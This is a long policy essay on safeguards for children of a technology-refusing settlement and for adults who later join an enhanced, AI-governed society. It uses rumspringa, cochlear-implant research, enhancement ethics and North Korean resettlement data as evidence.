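The Amish have a custom that seems to offer their children a real choice. At about sixteen, young people enter *rumspringa*, a period when they have more freedom and the church's rules do not yet fully bind them. It ends when they either ask for baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties, or decide not to join the church. Kelly writes that they may wear ordinary clothes, buy cars, listen to music and go to parties, so that those who join are "fully cognizant" of what they are giving up.

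Amish people who leave before baptism can usually stay on reasonable terms with their families. In stricter churches, members shun someone who leaves after baptism, and may refuse to eat at the same table or do business with her. Leaving is therefore much easier during Rumspringa, the adolescent years before baptism, than it is for a baptized member who changes her mind at thirty.

Steven Mazie argued in *Consenting Adults?* (2005) that rumspringa does not give young people an adequate chance to leave. By sixteen, they have been out of school for about two years and have few qualifications for work outside. Nearly everyone they love belongs to the church and hopes they will join it. Most live at home throughout, and many spend rumspringa going to hymn-singing evenings with other Amish teenagers. Those who go wild at beer parties still learn little about living and working outside the community.

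Leon told Kelly that of about 300 friends his age in his church, only two or three, or about 1%, had left, and that even they had joined groups that live more simply than most Americans. Researchers who study the Amish usually put the share who don't join at around 15%, with large differences between churches, so either Leon's friends were unusual or he underestimated how many had left. Neither figure settles the argument, because young people may stay because they are happy or because they are afraid to leave. It would help to know whether Amish teenagers would join at the same rate if two more years of school and some savings made leaving easier. If they did, Mazie's objection would be much weaker.

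The groups that Leon's friends joined are worth copying. Someone who finds the Old Order too strict can move to a less strict Amish or Mennonite church nearby, where members have cars and telephones but sing much the same hymns. People from the settlement would similarly benefit from a town outside that keeps its AI in the background, where they could live for a few years before deciding whether to go farther.

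### What a drafter could require

The settlement could protect its young people with guaranteed teaching, a period living outside, money when they reach adulthood, or an adult who speaks for the child. If it had 10,000 residents spread evenly across ages up to eighty, 125 would turn eighteen each year, and that figure can be used to estimate what each safeguard would involve.

| Safeguard | What it would take each year | What the community gives up |
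|---|---|---|
| Five hours a week of required lessons, from age 8 to 16 | About 13 teachers for 1,000 pupils in classes of 20 | Full control over what children learn |
| One year outside at eighteen | 125 young people away at any time | Their labour for a year, and some of them for good |
| $50,000 for everyone at eighteen | $6.25 million, or $625 per resident | A practical hold over those who can't afford to go |
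| Two private hours a year with an advocate, from age 10 to 18 | 2,000 hours, or one or two full-time advocates | Some family privacy |

The outside world could easily pay for all of this, so the founders' objections will mostly be about influence.

The required lessons can be narrow. Children need to read the language people use outside, know roughly how people there live, and understand that they may leave and how to do it. They don't need to hear that the outside world is better. Someone will have to revise the lessons every few years, because a description from year 10 would mislead a pupil in year 60. Religious founders may find even this hard to accept, and they are right that a child who knows other people live differently holds her beliefs differently from one who doesn't. But if a settlement could survive only by keeping its children from finding out, the whole burden of its survival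 would fall on them.

A year outside teaches young people far more than any lesson, but it is also the safeguard most likely to empty the settlement. It shouldn't be compulsory, since forcing someone into the AI order at eighteen would repeat the founders' mistake of choosing for them. Those who go need the same protection from tailored persuasion as anyone considering leaving. They should also avoid changes they can't undo. An Amish teenager who buys a car can sell it and go home, but a young man who has had his memory enhanced may find that home no longer suits him. A year outside isn't practical for a settlement many light years away, which would need to rely on other safeguards.

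A payment at adulthood works best if everyone gets it, whether they stay or leave. Paying only those who leave would cost much less, about $625,000 a year if one in ten left, but it would reward leaving, and the founders could fairly call it a bribe. If those who stay can spend the same sum on a house or a herd of cattle, the payment favors neither choice. Parents and elders must not be able to collect the money, so the outside world should hold it in the young person's name.

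Hutterite colonies own their farms in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members whom a Manitoba colony had expelled for joining another church asked for a share of its property. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to own nothing individually. The colony had a reasonable case, since every payment to someone who leaves reduces what the remaining members live on, and a few large payments could bankrupt a farm. Paying people who leave with money that never belonged to the community avoids this problem.

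The advocate would do what Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to do, but regularly. She would meet each child alone, answer questions honestly, and help anyone who wanted to leave or was in danger. The founders will worry that she is a recruiter, so neither her pay nor her job should depend on how many children leave, and residents should have a say in appointing her. Some parents will coach their children before the meetings, but it is hard to keep that up for sixteen meetings over eight years.

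If the founders would accept only one safeguard, it should probably be the advocate, because she can notice when the other safeguards are missing. She could find out that a twelve-year-old can't read, or that a seventeen-year-old has never heard that she may leave. She would also have to respond to children who ask to leave before they are old enough to decide alone. A visit to a cousin outside is easy to arrange and reverse. If a thirteen-year-old wants to move away permanently and is in no danger at home, the advocate should usually ask her to wait, make sure she gets the lessons she needs in the meantime, and come back to ask her again.

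## Making enhancement available to people who start late

A thirteen-year-old can wait a few years before deciding whether to leave the settlement, but she is already too old for a treatment that has to begin in infancy. Amodei fears a gap between people who accept new technology and people who refuse it. That gap would be easy to close if latecomers could take the same enhancements the others took. Whether they can depends on how decades without enhancement affect the body and brain.

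### When waiting hurts and when it helps

Delay is most harmful when an enhancement only works if it is started before a certain point. But treatments improve over time, so someone who starts in year 60 gets a better version than anyone could have had in year 0.

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that steady improvement in enhancements disadvantages people who enhance themselves early. He compares enhancement to buying a phone when a better model is always a few months away. People can replace some enhancements as easily as a phone, but they keep others for life. In *Yesterday's child* (2019), Sparrow applies this argument to gene editing, which can make large changes only in an embryo. Children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030 but worse genes than those conceived in 2040, and nobody could update the older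 children's genes to match.

Late joiners would therefore do well with some kinds of enhancement and badly with others.

| Enhancement | Can an adult start? | Can she update it later? | Position of a settler who starts in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn device, such as a powered exoskeleton | Yes | Yes | She gets the newest model |
| Drug | Usually | Usually, unless the old drug causes dependence or weakens the new one | She gets the newest drug |
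| Surgical implant | Perhaps not, if the brain must learn to use it in childhood | Perhaps not, if surgery has left scars or damaged nerves | She may do better than people with old implants, or get little benefit |
| Edited embryo | No | No | She has missed it, but her future children could have the newest edits |

Suppose a treatment's strength grows at a rate *g* each year, and the share of its benefit that a person can still get shrinks at a rate *c* with each year of age. Someone who waits *t* years gets exp((*g* − *c*)*t*) times the benefit she would have got at the start. The woman whose parents brought her to the settlement at five is now sixty-five, so she has waited 60 years. If *g* is 5% and *c* is 3%, she gets 3.3 times the original benefit. If *g* is only 2%, she gets 0.55 times as much. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

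With either value of *g*, a five-year-old treated in year 60 gets six times as much as the woman does. Waiting could therefore leave her better off but still far behind children treated that year. If the window closes completely, no amount of improvement helps her.

Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem for supporters of enhancement, but doesn't think it settles the case against enhancement. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that Sparrow is speculating about how fast gene editing will advance. Sparrow accepts that his argument needs rapid progress, and sets aside a singularity, in which progress would be even faster. An AI order might improve its treatments very quickly for twenty years and then reach physical limits. A settler who started in year 60 would then get much the same version as someone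 who started in year 25, and her only disadvantage would be the treatment windows she had missed.

### Growing up among enhanced people

Late joiners also miss growing up in the new world. McCluskey considered an extreme case in *Will young ems be created?* (2016). Ems are emulated minds, which the economist Robin Hanson imagines people making by scanning human brains and emulating them on computers. McCluskey expected people who became ems as children to adapt better to em society than those who uploaded as adults, and so to be more productive. He called this "bad news" for anyone who, like him, hoped to upload as an adult and would still need a job.

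McCluskey describes these thoughts as speculative and offers no data. The idea is plausible, since people who move to another country as small children usually end up with a better accent than their parents. But the disadvantage of starting late mostly affects competition for jobs. If late joiners have a reserved share to live on, they need not be as productive as their neighbours. They may still mind needing explanations in conversations that everyone else follows easily.

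### What a cochlear implant gives the brain

Nobody has yet enhanced people in the ways these writers imagine, so the best evidence about starting late comes from cochlear implants, a treatment for deafness. A microphone and processor, usually worn behind the ear, send signals through the skin to electrodes that a surgeon has threaded into the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* explains that up to 22 electrodes do the work of 20,000 hair cells, which normally turn sound into nerve signals. Each electrode stimulates a different place along the cochlea, and the brain interprets the place as pitch. The signal is much coarser than in ordinary hearing, and the brain has to learn what it means.

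Babies are good at learning to interpret sound. According to *Cochlear Implantation in Infants*, early sounds organize the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes hearing, into a map of frequencies. New connections there form fastest at around two to four years of age. In *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the brain's capacity to reorganize itself through experience is greatest in roughly the first three and a half years and much lower after seven.

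Hearing and language have separate developmental windows. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* notes that deaf children whose deaf families sign to them reach language milestones at about the same ages as hearing children. A deaf baby whose parents don't sign may have almost no language until a doctor switches on the implant. Some of the harm attributed to late implants may therefore come from years with almost no language, which signing would have prevented.

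Even closely related skills may have different windows for learning. In *Effects of Early Auditory Experience on Word Learning and Speech Perception* (2010), children who got cochlear implants earlier did no better at perceiving speech than children who got them later, but the researchers thought there might be an earlier window for learning to connect a word's sound with its meaning. A drafter will probably need to consider separately whether each enhanced ability has a window.

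### Results by age

*Age at intervention for permanent hearing loss* (2017) reports a prospective study in which researchers tested the language of 350 children with hearing loss at age five. Children who got implants at 24 months scored 21.4 points lower than those who got them at 6 months (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 33.8). That difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the average to around the bottom 8%.

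Hariz, Alkoheji and colleagues (2026), in *Receptive Vocabulary Outcomes in Children with Cochlear Implants*, tested 103 children with implants in four Gulf countries, at an average age of seven and a half. Among those with no other difficulties, 3 of the 40 whose implants were switched on by 24 months understood fewer words than expected for their age, compared with 11 of the 23 who started later. Children with additional difficulties did worse in both groups. The researchers tested each child only once, all the children had received intensive speech therapy, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the implant maker Cochlear.

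Researchers can't ethically assign babies at random to wait, so other differences between families may explain part of these results. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that children of better-educated parents tend to get implants earlier and have better language, even where families pay nothing. *A Systematic Review to Define the Speech and Language Benefit* (Bruijnzeel, Ziylan and colleagues, 2016) found consistent support for implanting early, but mostly in cohort studies with a moderate to high risk of bias, and it was uncertain whether implanting before twelve months added further benefit. *Identifying Developmental Language Disorder in Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* cites a meta-analysis that found no link between age at implantation and vocabulary, and another study in which wearing the device full time mattered more than age. There is good evidence that a window exists,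 though the month when it begins to close is much less certain.

Adults who have been deaf since early childhood vary widely in how well they understand speech with a cochlear implant. *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* (Lahlou, Daoudi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 people who became deaf before age four and got implants between 16 and 55. After a year, they recognized an average of 36% of words without lip-reading. Fifteen recognized at least half the words and averaged 65%, close to the scores of implant users who lost their hearing as adults. Eight recognized no words at all. Scores then stayed about the same for up to ten years, so more practice didn't help the people who had started badly.

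Age at surgery didn't distinguish the patients who did well from those who did badly. Before surgery, the ones who did well had understood more speech with hearing aids and had spoken more clearly. All but two of the 34 patients already used spoken language, so the results would probably be worse for deaf adults in general.

*Long-Term Asymmetric Hearing Affects Cochlear Implantation Outcomes Differently in Adults* suggests that a little early use can keep an ability available. Adults with early hearing loss scored 46.5% on speech when surgeons implanted their better ear and 19.3% when they implanted the poorer one. Adults who lost their hearing later scored about 48% with either ear. If some enhancements behave similarly, the settlement's children might benefit from a modest early treatment or practice that keeps a pathway working, even if they never use the full enhancement. This is a guess,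 but it would be fairly cheap to investigate before year 0.

A late start can also be worthwhile when the measured benefit is tiny. *Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation* notes that people who became deaf early and got implants late are consistently satisfied, even when their hearing has barely improved. In the study by Lahlou and colleagues, 32 of the 34 wore their implants all day. A person who can't follow a conversation may still like being able to hear a car coming. So the sixty-five-year-old woman, not an official, should decide whether treatment is worthwhile for a tenth of the usual benefit.

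### Whether the implant is a remedy

Many Deaf people, who use the capital D to refer to a community that signs, reject the assumption that deafness needs a remedy. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf in the United States condemned the government's approval of cochlear implants for children. Critics such as the psychologist Harlan Lane argued that Deaf people are a linguistic minority with their own history, humour and art, and that surgeons were operating on healthy children to make them resemble the majority. Doctors and teachers often told parents not to sign, so that the child would concentrate on speech. A child whose implant worked badly could then grow up without full command of any language. Deaf people also had fewer others to sign with as more children joined the hearing world.

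The association softened its position in 2000, accepting implants as one option but rejecting the idea that they cure deafness. The critics were right about sign language, as the children of signing families show, and signing would also have given children a language if their implants failed. The critics have a harder time answering an adult who wishes her parents had chosen the implant, because she can learn to sign at thirty but may never learn to understand speech.

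People in the settlement could make a similar complaint about the word "enhancement". A woman with an ordinary memory has nothing wrong with her, and an outside doctor who records her as impaired would be treating her parents' way of life as a disorder. The offer should describe what a treatment does, its drawbacks and how well it works at her age, without suggesting that she is incomplete.

Parents have to decide about a cochlear implant early because the developmental window starts to close before the child can talk. If they wait until she can choose, they have in effect chosen against it. More than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, most of whom have never known a Deaf adult when they make the decision. Parents in the settlement would instead be unfamiliar with the enhanced life they were turning down. A good tutor may later make up for much of what parents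 kept out of their children's schooling, but can't restore a developmental period that has passed.

The outside world could at least publish a list of treatments known to work only within a certain period of life, update it every few years, and give it to every expectant parent. Some founders will see this as pressure. They could reasonably insist that the list include each treatment's risks and separate treatments for illness from improvements on ordinary health.

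Families with babies should also get priority. If a couple ask to leave with a six-month-old and officials take eighteen months to answer, the delay might permanently harm the child even if it does the parents no harm.

### Could medicine reopen a window?

*Audiovisual spoken word training can promote or impede auditory-only perceptual learning* reports that opinion about late implants has already become more hopeful. Reopening the window would be a much bigger step, and the best evidence so far that this is possible comes from rats.

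The brain becomes less flexible with age partly because nets of protein and sugar form around certain nerve cells and hold their connections in place. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in adult rats with an enzyme. When they then kept one of each rat's eyes shut, the visual cortex shifted its responses toward the open eye, as it normally does only in young animals. In 2008 another group found that fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, had a similar effect, and adult rats given the drug recovered sight in an eye that had been weak since infancy.

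Fluoxetine has done less for people. Henri Huttunen and colleagues gave about forty adults with a lazy eye either fluoxetine or a placebo during ten weeks of visual training, and reported in 2018 that the drug added nothing to the training. A small 2013 trial of valproate, an epilepsy drug, by Judit Gervain and colleagues was more encouraging. Young men who took it became somewhat better at naming musical notes by ear, though they still got most of them wrong. People seldom acquire this skill after early childhood.

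A superintelligence could presumably do much better, since these researchers were using imprecise drugs developed for other purposes. But plasticity only gives a person the chance to learn. A deaf adult with a toddler's auditory cortex would still need something like a toddler's years of listening. She might also lose some of what she had learned, because the normal loss of plasticity with age helps keep old skills stable.

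The AI might skip the learning and build the connections that a hearing childhood would have produced. This would be quicker, but it would give her the results of experiences she never had. Nobody knows whether this is possible, so founders who turn down a treatment for their children shouldn't count on someone reopening the developmental window later.

Even when an enhancement would be easy to provide to adults, someone has to develop the adult version. If everyone in the outside world gets the enhancement before birth, nobody there needs that version, and a thousand people applying to rejoin are a tiny market. The promise should therefore commit the outside world to developing and maintaining adult versions wherever they are possible, before anyone asks for them.

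### Would she still be the same person?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that even if all the treatments work, a person would still have good reason to refuse the largest ones. His argument, as Brennan (2023) sets it out in *Weak transhumanism*, distinguishes moderate enhancement, which takes people's abilities up to or just beyond what is now possible for humans, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. A radically enhanced person would find her earlier experiences and achievements boring, stop caring about them, and gradually forget them, so her earlier self would in effect be dead. Agar thinks someone deciding whether to undergo radical enhancement should judge it by her current values, because the values that would approve of it belong to someone who doesn't exist yet.

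An eighty-year-old founder who spent sixty years building a village has a lot to lose from enhancement, because afterward she might care about the village no more than most adults care about a sandcastle they once built. Ordinary aging also changes what people care about. A woman of sixty-five seldom cares about what she loved at five, and nobody thinks the child was killed. But that change took sixty years, and she made friends and kept promises throughout.

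Brennan replies that people can reach the same level of enhancement in moderate steps. One generation improves itself a little, the result becomes normal, and the next generation improves on that. Eventually people have abilities that we would call radical, though nobody has lived through a radical change. For this to work, later generations must receive the accumulated improvements before birth or in infancy, when they have hardly any settled self to lose.

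That protects humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help an adult who arrives in year 60 and wants to cover several generations of improvement within one life. Brennan is one of the few writers to discuss her case directly. He imagines an Amish-like group that declines every enhancement, but in which some members later want to catch up. He thinks it would be unfair to refuse them, even though Agar's worry about identity applies fully to them. He would allow enhancement case by case, after a medical and psychological assessment and a thorough consent process. He compares this to voluntary euthanasia, and says that such a person can rightly choose to "psychologically euthanise" herself.

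The comparison with assisted dying fits what might be at stake, but it also shows what could go wrong. A doctor who helps a patient die has to be sure that the patient isn't asking because nobody will look after her. An assessor would similarly have to be sure that a settler isn't giving up her old self just so she can rent a flat. The settler can choose freely only if she could also live decently outside the settlement without enhancement.

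Brennan discusses deep brain stimulation, which provides some evidence about how smaller changes to the brain feel. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and some patients develop new traits and wonder whether these come from them or from the device. Brennan expects people who want to be enhanced to cope better, because they are seeking a mental change, whereas the patients only wanted relief from their symptoms. He also recommends psychological support before and after, and honest comments from family and friends. Late joiners' family and friends are mostly still in the settlement, which is a good reason to let them visit.

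### Choosing what one can't imagine

L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they want. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say it is wonderful, but they now have vampires' preferences. You can't work out how good it would be for you, because you can't imagine it and don't know what you would care about afterward. Paul makes a similar point about having a child, and about gaining a new sense through a cochlear implant.

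Late joiners have more evidence than the founders had, since by year 60 millions of people may have had the same treatment. If 95% of them are glad, an applicant can reasonably expect to be glad too. Paul could reply that this doesn't tell the applicant what the new life is like, and that a treatment might make people glad of anything. People who had lived both ways would be the best witnesses. Researchers could give volunteers a reversible enhancement for a year, remove it, and ask whether they want it back. Even these volunteers might struggle to answer, because an ordinary memory may not hold much of what an enhanced mind understood.

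Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That question suits a curious woman of thirty better than a man who wants to leave the settlement only because his daughter has moved. He already knows he wants to talk to her, and officials should first find out whether he can do that without changing his brain.

### One large step or several small ones

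Offering enhancement in stages lets a person try a small change before she accepts a larger one. Doctors could begin with treatment that repairs her body and slows or stops ageing but leaves her mind as it is, so that an eighty-year-old would no longer have to hurry. She might then use an AI adviser that she can switch off, and later a memory drug that she can stop taking. Permanent changes to her brain would come last. She would have at least several months of ordinary life between stages.

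Dividing the enhancement into stages doesn't protect her identity, because the total change is the same. If each stage preserves 90% of her concerns, ten stages preserve 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is as much change as a single step that preserved 35%. Stages do give her time to fit each change into her life, and ten chances to stop.

Stages also partly answer Paul, because someone who has had a small improvement in memory has a better idea of what a larger one would be like. But the person who decides on the second stage has already been changed by the first. Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants would accept the whole change if doctors offered it at once, but that 90% agree to continue at each of five stages, so 59 end up fully changed. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the additional 39 learned that their fears were unfounded or whether each stage made the next one look more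 attractive than it should have.

The order of the stages can reduce this risk. Treatments should change what a person can do before they change what she wants, and no single treatment should do both. Before the first stage, she could write down what she wants to keep, such as her faith or her weekly visit to her sister, and choose a friend to read it back to her before each new decision. She should be free to overrule the note, since she will know more than she did when she wrote it. But if she wants to drop something she once thought essential, it is reasonable to ask her to wait six months.

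Some people will still prefer a single step. A long series of treatments is tiring, and a person halfway through may not fit in with either her old friends, who think more slowly than she does, or her new neighbours, who think faster. Some changes may also be impossible to make in stages, such as uploading, if it requires a scan that destroys the brain. People should be allowed to choose these changes too, but only after they have lived outside long enough to know their other options.

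People who stop partway through enhancement need continuing support. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant connected her directly to the internet. Then the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody makes the batteries, and she is worse off than if she had never had the implant. A settler who stops at the third of five stages could end up in the same position once everyone else has moved on. If the outside world invites people to stop at a stage, it should therefore maintain that version of the enhancement for as long as anyone uses it.

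## Making institutions that a newcomer can enter

Suppose the sixty-five-year-old woman leaves the settlement but decides against enhancing her mind. She has a passport, a vote and her share of the reserve. How useful these are to her depends on institutions that other people have spent sixty years adapting to their own needs.

### Equal rules at unequal speeds

The first lease offered to someone who rejoins might be two million words long, because every other tenant has an AI adviser that reads it in a second and negotiates each clause. At 250 words a minute, she would need about 133 hours to read it once. This could happen without her landlord trying to cheat her, because short leases would have disappeared once nobody wanted them.

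She could also lose in court even if the law were unbiased. If her opponent thinks a thousand times as fast as she does, a one-hour deadline gives him the equivalent of about six weeks. A judge who checked only that both sides had the same deadline would find nothing wrong.

A newcomer's vote would count as much as anyone's, but if the government put 300 questions a day to the public, she could consider only a few of them. Employers may expect a recruit to absorb ten years of a project's records in a morning. Friendship could be harder still, because people may talk too fast for her to follow and no law governs how fast they talk. She could remove many of these obstacles by enhancing her mind, but relying on that solution would make enhancement a condition of taking part.

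### Citizens from the first day

North Koreans who settle in South Korea face a milder version of this. The two states have been separate for about eighty years, longer than the settlement's sixty, but their people still share a language. *The contradictory effects of South Korean resettlement policy on North Koreans* (Hough, 2022) explains that newcomers have a right to citizenship because the South's constitution claims the whole peninsula. The law therefore treats a North Korean as belonging in the South even if nobody in her family has ever seen it. The settlers' grandchildren would need a similar rule.

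South Korea's Ministry of Unification counts 34,600 arrivals from North Korea up to 2026, of whom 72% were women. The intelligence service first holds newcomers for a security investigation. They were held for an average of 62 days between 2016 and 2025, about a month less than the legal limit, according to 세계일보's *탈북민 임시보호기간 평균 62일…법정 상한보다 한 달 짧아* (2026). They then spend twelve weeks at Hanawon, a government centre that prepares them for life in the South.

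After that, a single person gets 8 million won (about $5,600) in cash, 16 million won toward housing, and help finding a rented flat, according to the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*. She can get up to 25.1 million won more if she trains, earns a certificate or takes a job. Public universities charge her no tuition.

This money probably matters. Hough writes that unemployment and poverty among North Koreans rose immediately when the government cut support sharply in 1993, and that the problem lasted until a new law in 1997. But the people arriving also changed in those years, from a few privileged defectors to larger numbers fleeing hunger, so the cut may not explain all of the rise.

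### How newcomers fare

The Korea Hana Foundation, a government-affiliated body, interviewed about 2,500 North Koreans for its 2025 survey. King reports in *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* that 61.3% had jobs. That was 2.5 points below the rate for the general population, according to Blue Roof Politics' *North Korean Defectors Happy in the South*. They earned an average of 2.61 million won a month, about 18% less than the general average of 3.2 million. Their unemployment rate was 5.4%. A year earlier it was 6.3%, about twice the national rate, according to The Korea Times' *Unemployment rate among N. Korean defectors* (2024).

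North Koreans who resettle in South Korea have worse mental health than South Koreans. About 15% report suicidal thoughts, three times the rate among South Koreans. The difference in everyday stress is much smaller. *The association of education in a new society and social support* cites a 2018 survey in which 62.2% of North Koreans reported everyday stress, compared with 54.4% of South Koreans.

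Even so, 81.2% told the Hana Foundation they were satisfied with life in the South, the highest share since its surveys began in 2011. Respondents most often cited freedom as a reason for satisfaction and separation from family as a reason for dissatisfaction. Some may have overstated their satisfaction out of politeness, since the interviewers worked for a foundation that supports them. The survey also missed anyone unhappy enough to leave the country.

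The gaps probably shrink the longer people stay. In 2008, 44.9% of North Koreans in the South had jobs and 54.8% received basic income support. By 2025, 61.3% had jobs and 23.4% received support. About half of all those who had arrived by the end of 2008 had come in the previous three years, compared with about 2% at the end of 2025. Much of the improvement may therefore be because people had had longer to settle, though policy changes could also have helped.

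*Effects of Human Capital on the Economic Adjustment of North Korean Defectors* (2016) found that defectors' household income rises the longer they live in South Korea. *The immigrant wage gap and assimilation in Korea* (Kim and Lee, 2023) found that immigrants in general first earn 17% to 29% less than native workers and close the gap by about 1.55 percentage points a year. At that pace, they would take 11 to 19 years to catch up. A settler who arrives at sixty-five may not have that many working years left, unless treatment for ageing extends their working life.

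Few North Koreans who settle in the South seem to leave it. According to Kim's *North Korean defectors choosing third countries over South Korea*, police looked into 900 people whose addresses were unknown in 2017 and found that 746 had moved abroad, about 2% of all arrivals up to then. NK News reported that the ministry later rejected a news report that nearly 800 people had left in recent years, and said that only 20 had emigrated between 2016 and 2020. The figures may differ because people can live abroad for years without formally emigrating. The ministry now has 31,541 North Koreans on its register, about 9% fewer than have arrived, but that difference includes people who have died.

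A few North Korean defectors go back to the North and then return to the South. NK News' *Five North Korean re-defectors returned to South Korea since 2013* reports that the authorities detained all five under the National Security Act. The settlement's agreement shouldn't make it a crime to change one's mind twice.

### Schooling, trauma and prejudice

A North Korean who earns less than her neighbour may have the wrong schooling, poor health, a prejudiced employer, or quite possibly all three. Researchers can only partly separate these causes.

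Nearly all newcomers have some schooling. By the ministry's figures, 69% had attended secondary school in the North and another 17.5% had attended college or university, but much of what they learned is of little use to a Southern employer. *Effects of Human Capital* found that people who had traded informally in the North did better in the South, and that skills gained in the North mattered more overall than skills gained after arrival. Informal traders had already practised skills that are useful in a market economy. The settlement could give its children similar practice by using the outside world's simplest lease and small-claims procedure for its own affairs.

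Poor health has its own lasting effect. Health-insurance records show that North Korean refugees who were ill when they arrived in South Korea still did worse in the labour market more than ten years later, and that illness harmed their prospects more than it harmed those of comparable South Koreans. *Mental health status of North Korean refugees in South Korea* describes both traumatic events before arrival and discrimination afterward. Most settlers would have no such trauma, and an AI order could presumably treat those who did, so poor health may be the cause that matters least for them.

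Prejudice is easier to see in single cases than in averages. Hough describes Hyangmi, an accountant with years of experience who struggled to find work in the South until she started saying she was Chinese. Her training hadn't changed, so her story points to prejudice, although employers may also have wanted someone fluent in Chinese. In a 2023 report cited by the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Desperation to Hope*, 71.2% of North Koreans surveyed felt they had faced discrimination at work at least once. The Asia Foundation's *North Korean Refugee Entrepreneurs in South Korea* surveyed 131 business owners, who thought discrimination was real but less common than people assume. That may be partly because business owners don't need an employer to hire them.

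Differences such as accent seem to cause more discrimination against North Koreans in South Korea than a lack of skill does. Among those who reported discrimination in 2021, 77.7% blamed such differences and 20.1% blamed a lack of professional knowledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hard to endure ostracism even after finding a job*. The government urges private firms to hire more North Koreans, but about half of central government agencies employed none in each year from 2021 to 2025, as 조 (2026) reported in *탈북민 고용 확대 나선 정부…정작 중앙행정기관 절반은 ‘0명’*.

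Newcomers' own attitudes may also hold them back. *North Korean refugees' implicit bias against South Korea predicts market earnings* describes trading and bargaining games in which refugees with a stronger unconscious bias against the South aimed for lower profits and earned less. The link remained after the researchers accounted for education and other skills. The games involved no hiring, so prejudiced employers can't directly explain the result, though they might have shaped the attitudes that refugees brought to the games.

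People who were privileged in North Korea tend to find work more easily in the South, but they aren't necessarily happier there. Defectors who belonged to the ruling Workers' Party have higher household incomes in the South, yet *Determinants of happiness among North Korean defectors* (2025) found them less happy than other defectors. Similarly, a founder who has led the settlement's council for thirty years might earn a good living outside but miss being important.

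Help can also lower a newcomer's standing. Hough argues that special training and cash rewards for keeping a job make North Koreans look unskilled and unreliable. South Koreans who struggle to pay for university resent North Koreans who get in by an easier route and pay nothing. A society transformed by superintelligence could afford free tuition for everyone, which would remove some of that resentment, but people would still compete for places at the best-known universities.

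Eligibility rules can also miss people. The Migration Policy Institute's *Slipping through the Cracks in South Korea* reports that 71% of the roughly 1,800 children and young people in the South with a North Korean mother were born in a third country, mostly China, and that policy has not yet been adapted to their situation. If the settlement were around another star, a promise to "people born in the settlement" would exclude every child born on the ship.

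Settlers would probably find it harder to adapt than North Koreans do in the South. A North Korean can learn a Southern accent and Southern paperwork in a few years because her neighbours' minds work much like hers. A settler's neighbours might read two million words in a second, and she may never learn to do that.

### Rules that people can learn

The outside world could keep its basic rules simple enough for anyone to learn. In his 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky sketched what would make a world run by humanity's idealized values a "Nice Place To Live". It should have a small set of background rules and not try to perfect every detail of people's lives. People should be able to understand and predict how the rules work, and learn all of them in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky thought such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

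These rules would resemble laws of nature more than regulations. Yudkowsky's example of a present-day rule is that people grow old, weaken and die. A future one might be that nobody can physically injure another person. A newcomer could learn that in a minute, so such rules would help newcomers as well as people already there. But people build leases, courts and manners on top of the background rules, and these could still become too complicated to follow. Even a newcomer who understood the background rules could lose out in dealings with far more capable people.

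The proposal doesn't guarantee any of this either. Yudkowsky left these features out of the AI's initial design, partly because they were guesses and partly because it is harder to remove such a feature later than to add one. Humanity might also not want to live in such a world. The design would let humanity replace the whole system, but that wouldn't help an individual tenant who can't understand their lease.

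A drafter who wants the rules to be learnable therefore has to write that into the promise and specify who must be able to learn them. Otherwise "reasonable time" could come to mean a second once everyone in the outside world is enhanced. The outside world could test its procedures by giving twenty unenhanced settlers twelve weeks of lessons, the length of Hanawon's course, and then asking each to rent a flat, dispute a bill and see a doctor. If most failed, it should simplify the procedures before lengthening the course. It should repeat the test every few years with people who haven't taken it.

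### Many societies under one framework

A more ambitious design would give newcomers many societies to choose from. Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a "framework for utopias", in which people start whatever communities they like and a minimal state protects everyone's rights, including the right to leave. Ramsahoye (2026) argues in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that this framework has become the closest thing to a consensus among AI alignment researchers and related groups about what a good future looks like.

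Ramsahoye compares possible futures by how well each culture keeps its identity and how easily people and ideas move between cultures. The best future scores fairly high on both. If cultures are weak and borders are open, a single culture may replace all the others. If borders close completely, people can neither leave nor enter, which Ramsahoye calls lock-in and lock-out.

A settler needs open borders, but they may not be enough. Nozick's communities can choose their members, and in his model they have no reason to admit someone who would take more than she gives. Ramsahoye expects a culture with a strong identity to assimilate newcomers, but someone with an ordinary memory may be unable to assimilate. Even among North Koreans who had moved to South Korea, 86% in the 2023 survey agreed that they should give up their "North Korean way of thinking or their habits" to fit in.

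The framework therefore works better for people who already live in an enhanced society. When they move to another one, they bring an AI adviser, records that officials can read, and a mind that works at the usual speed. A settler has the same right to cross the border but brings none of these.

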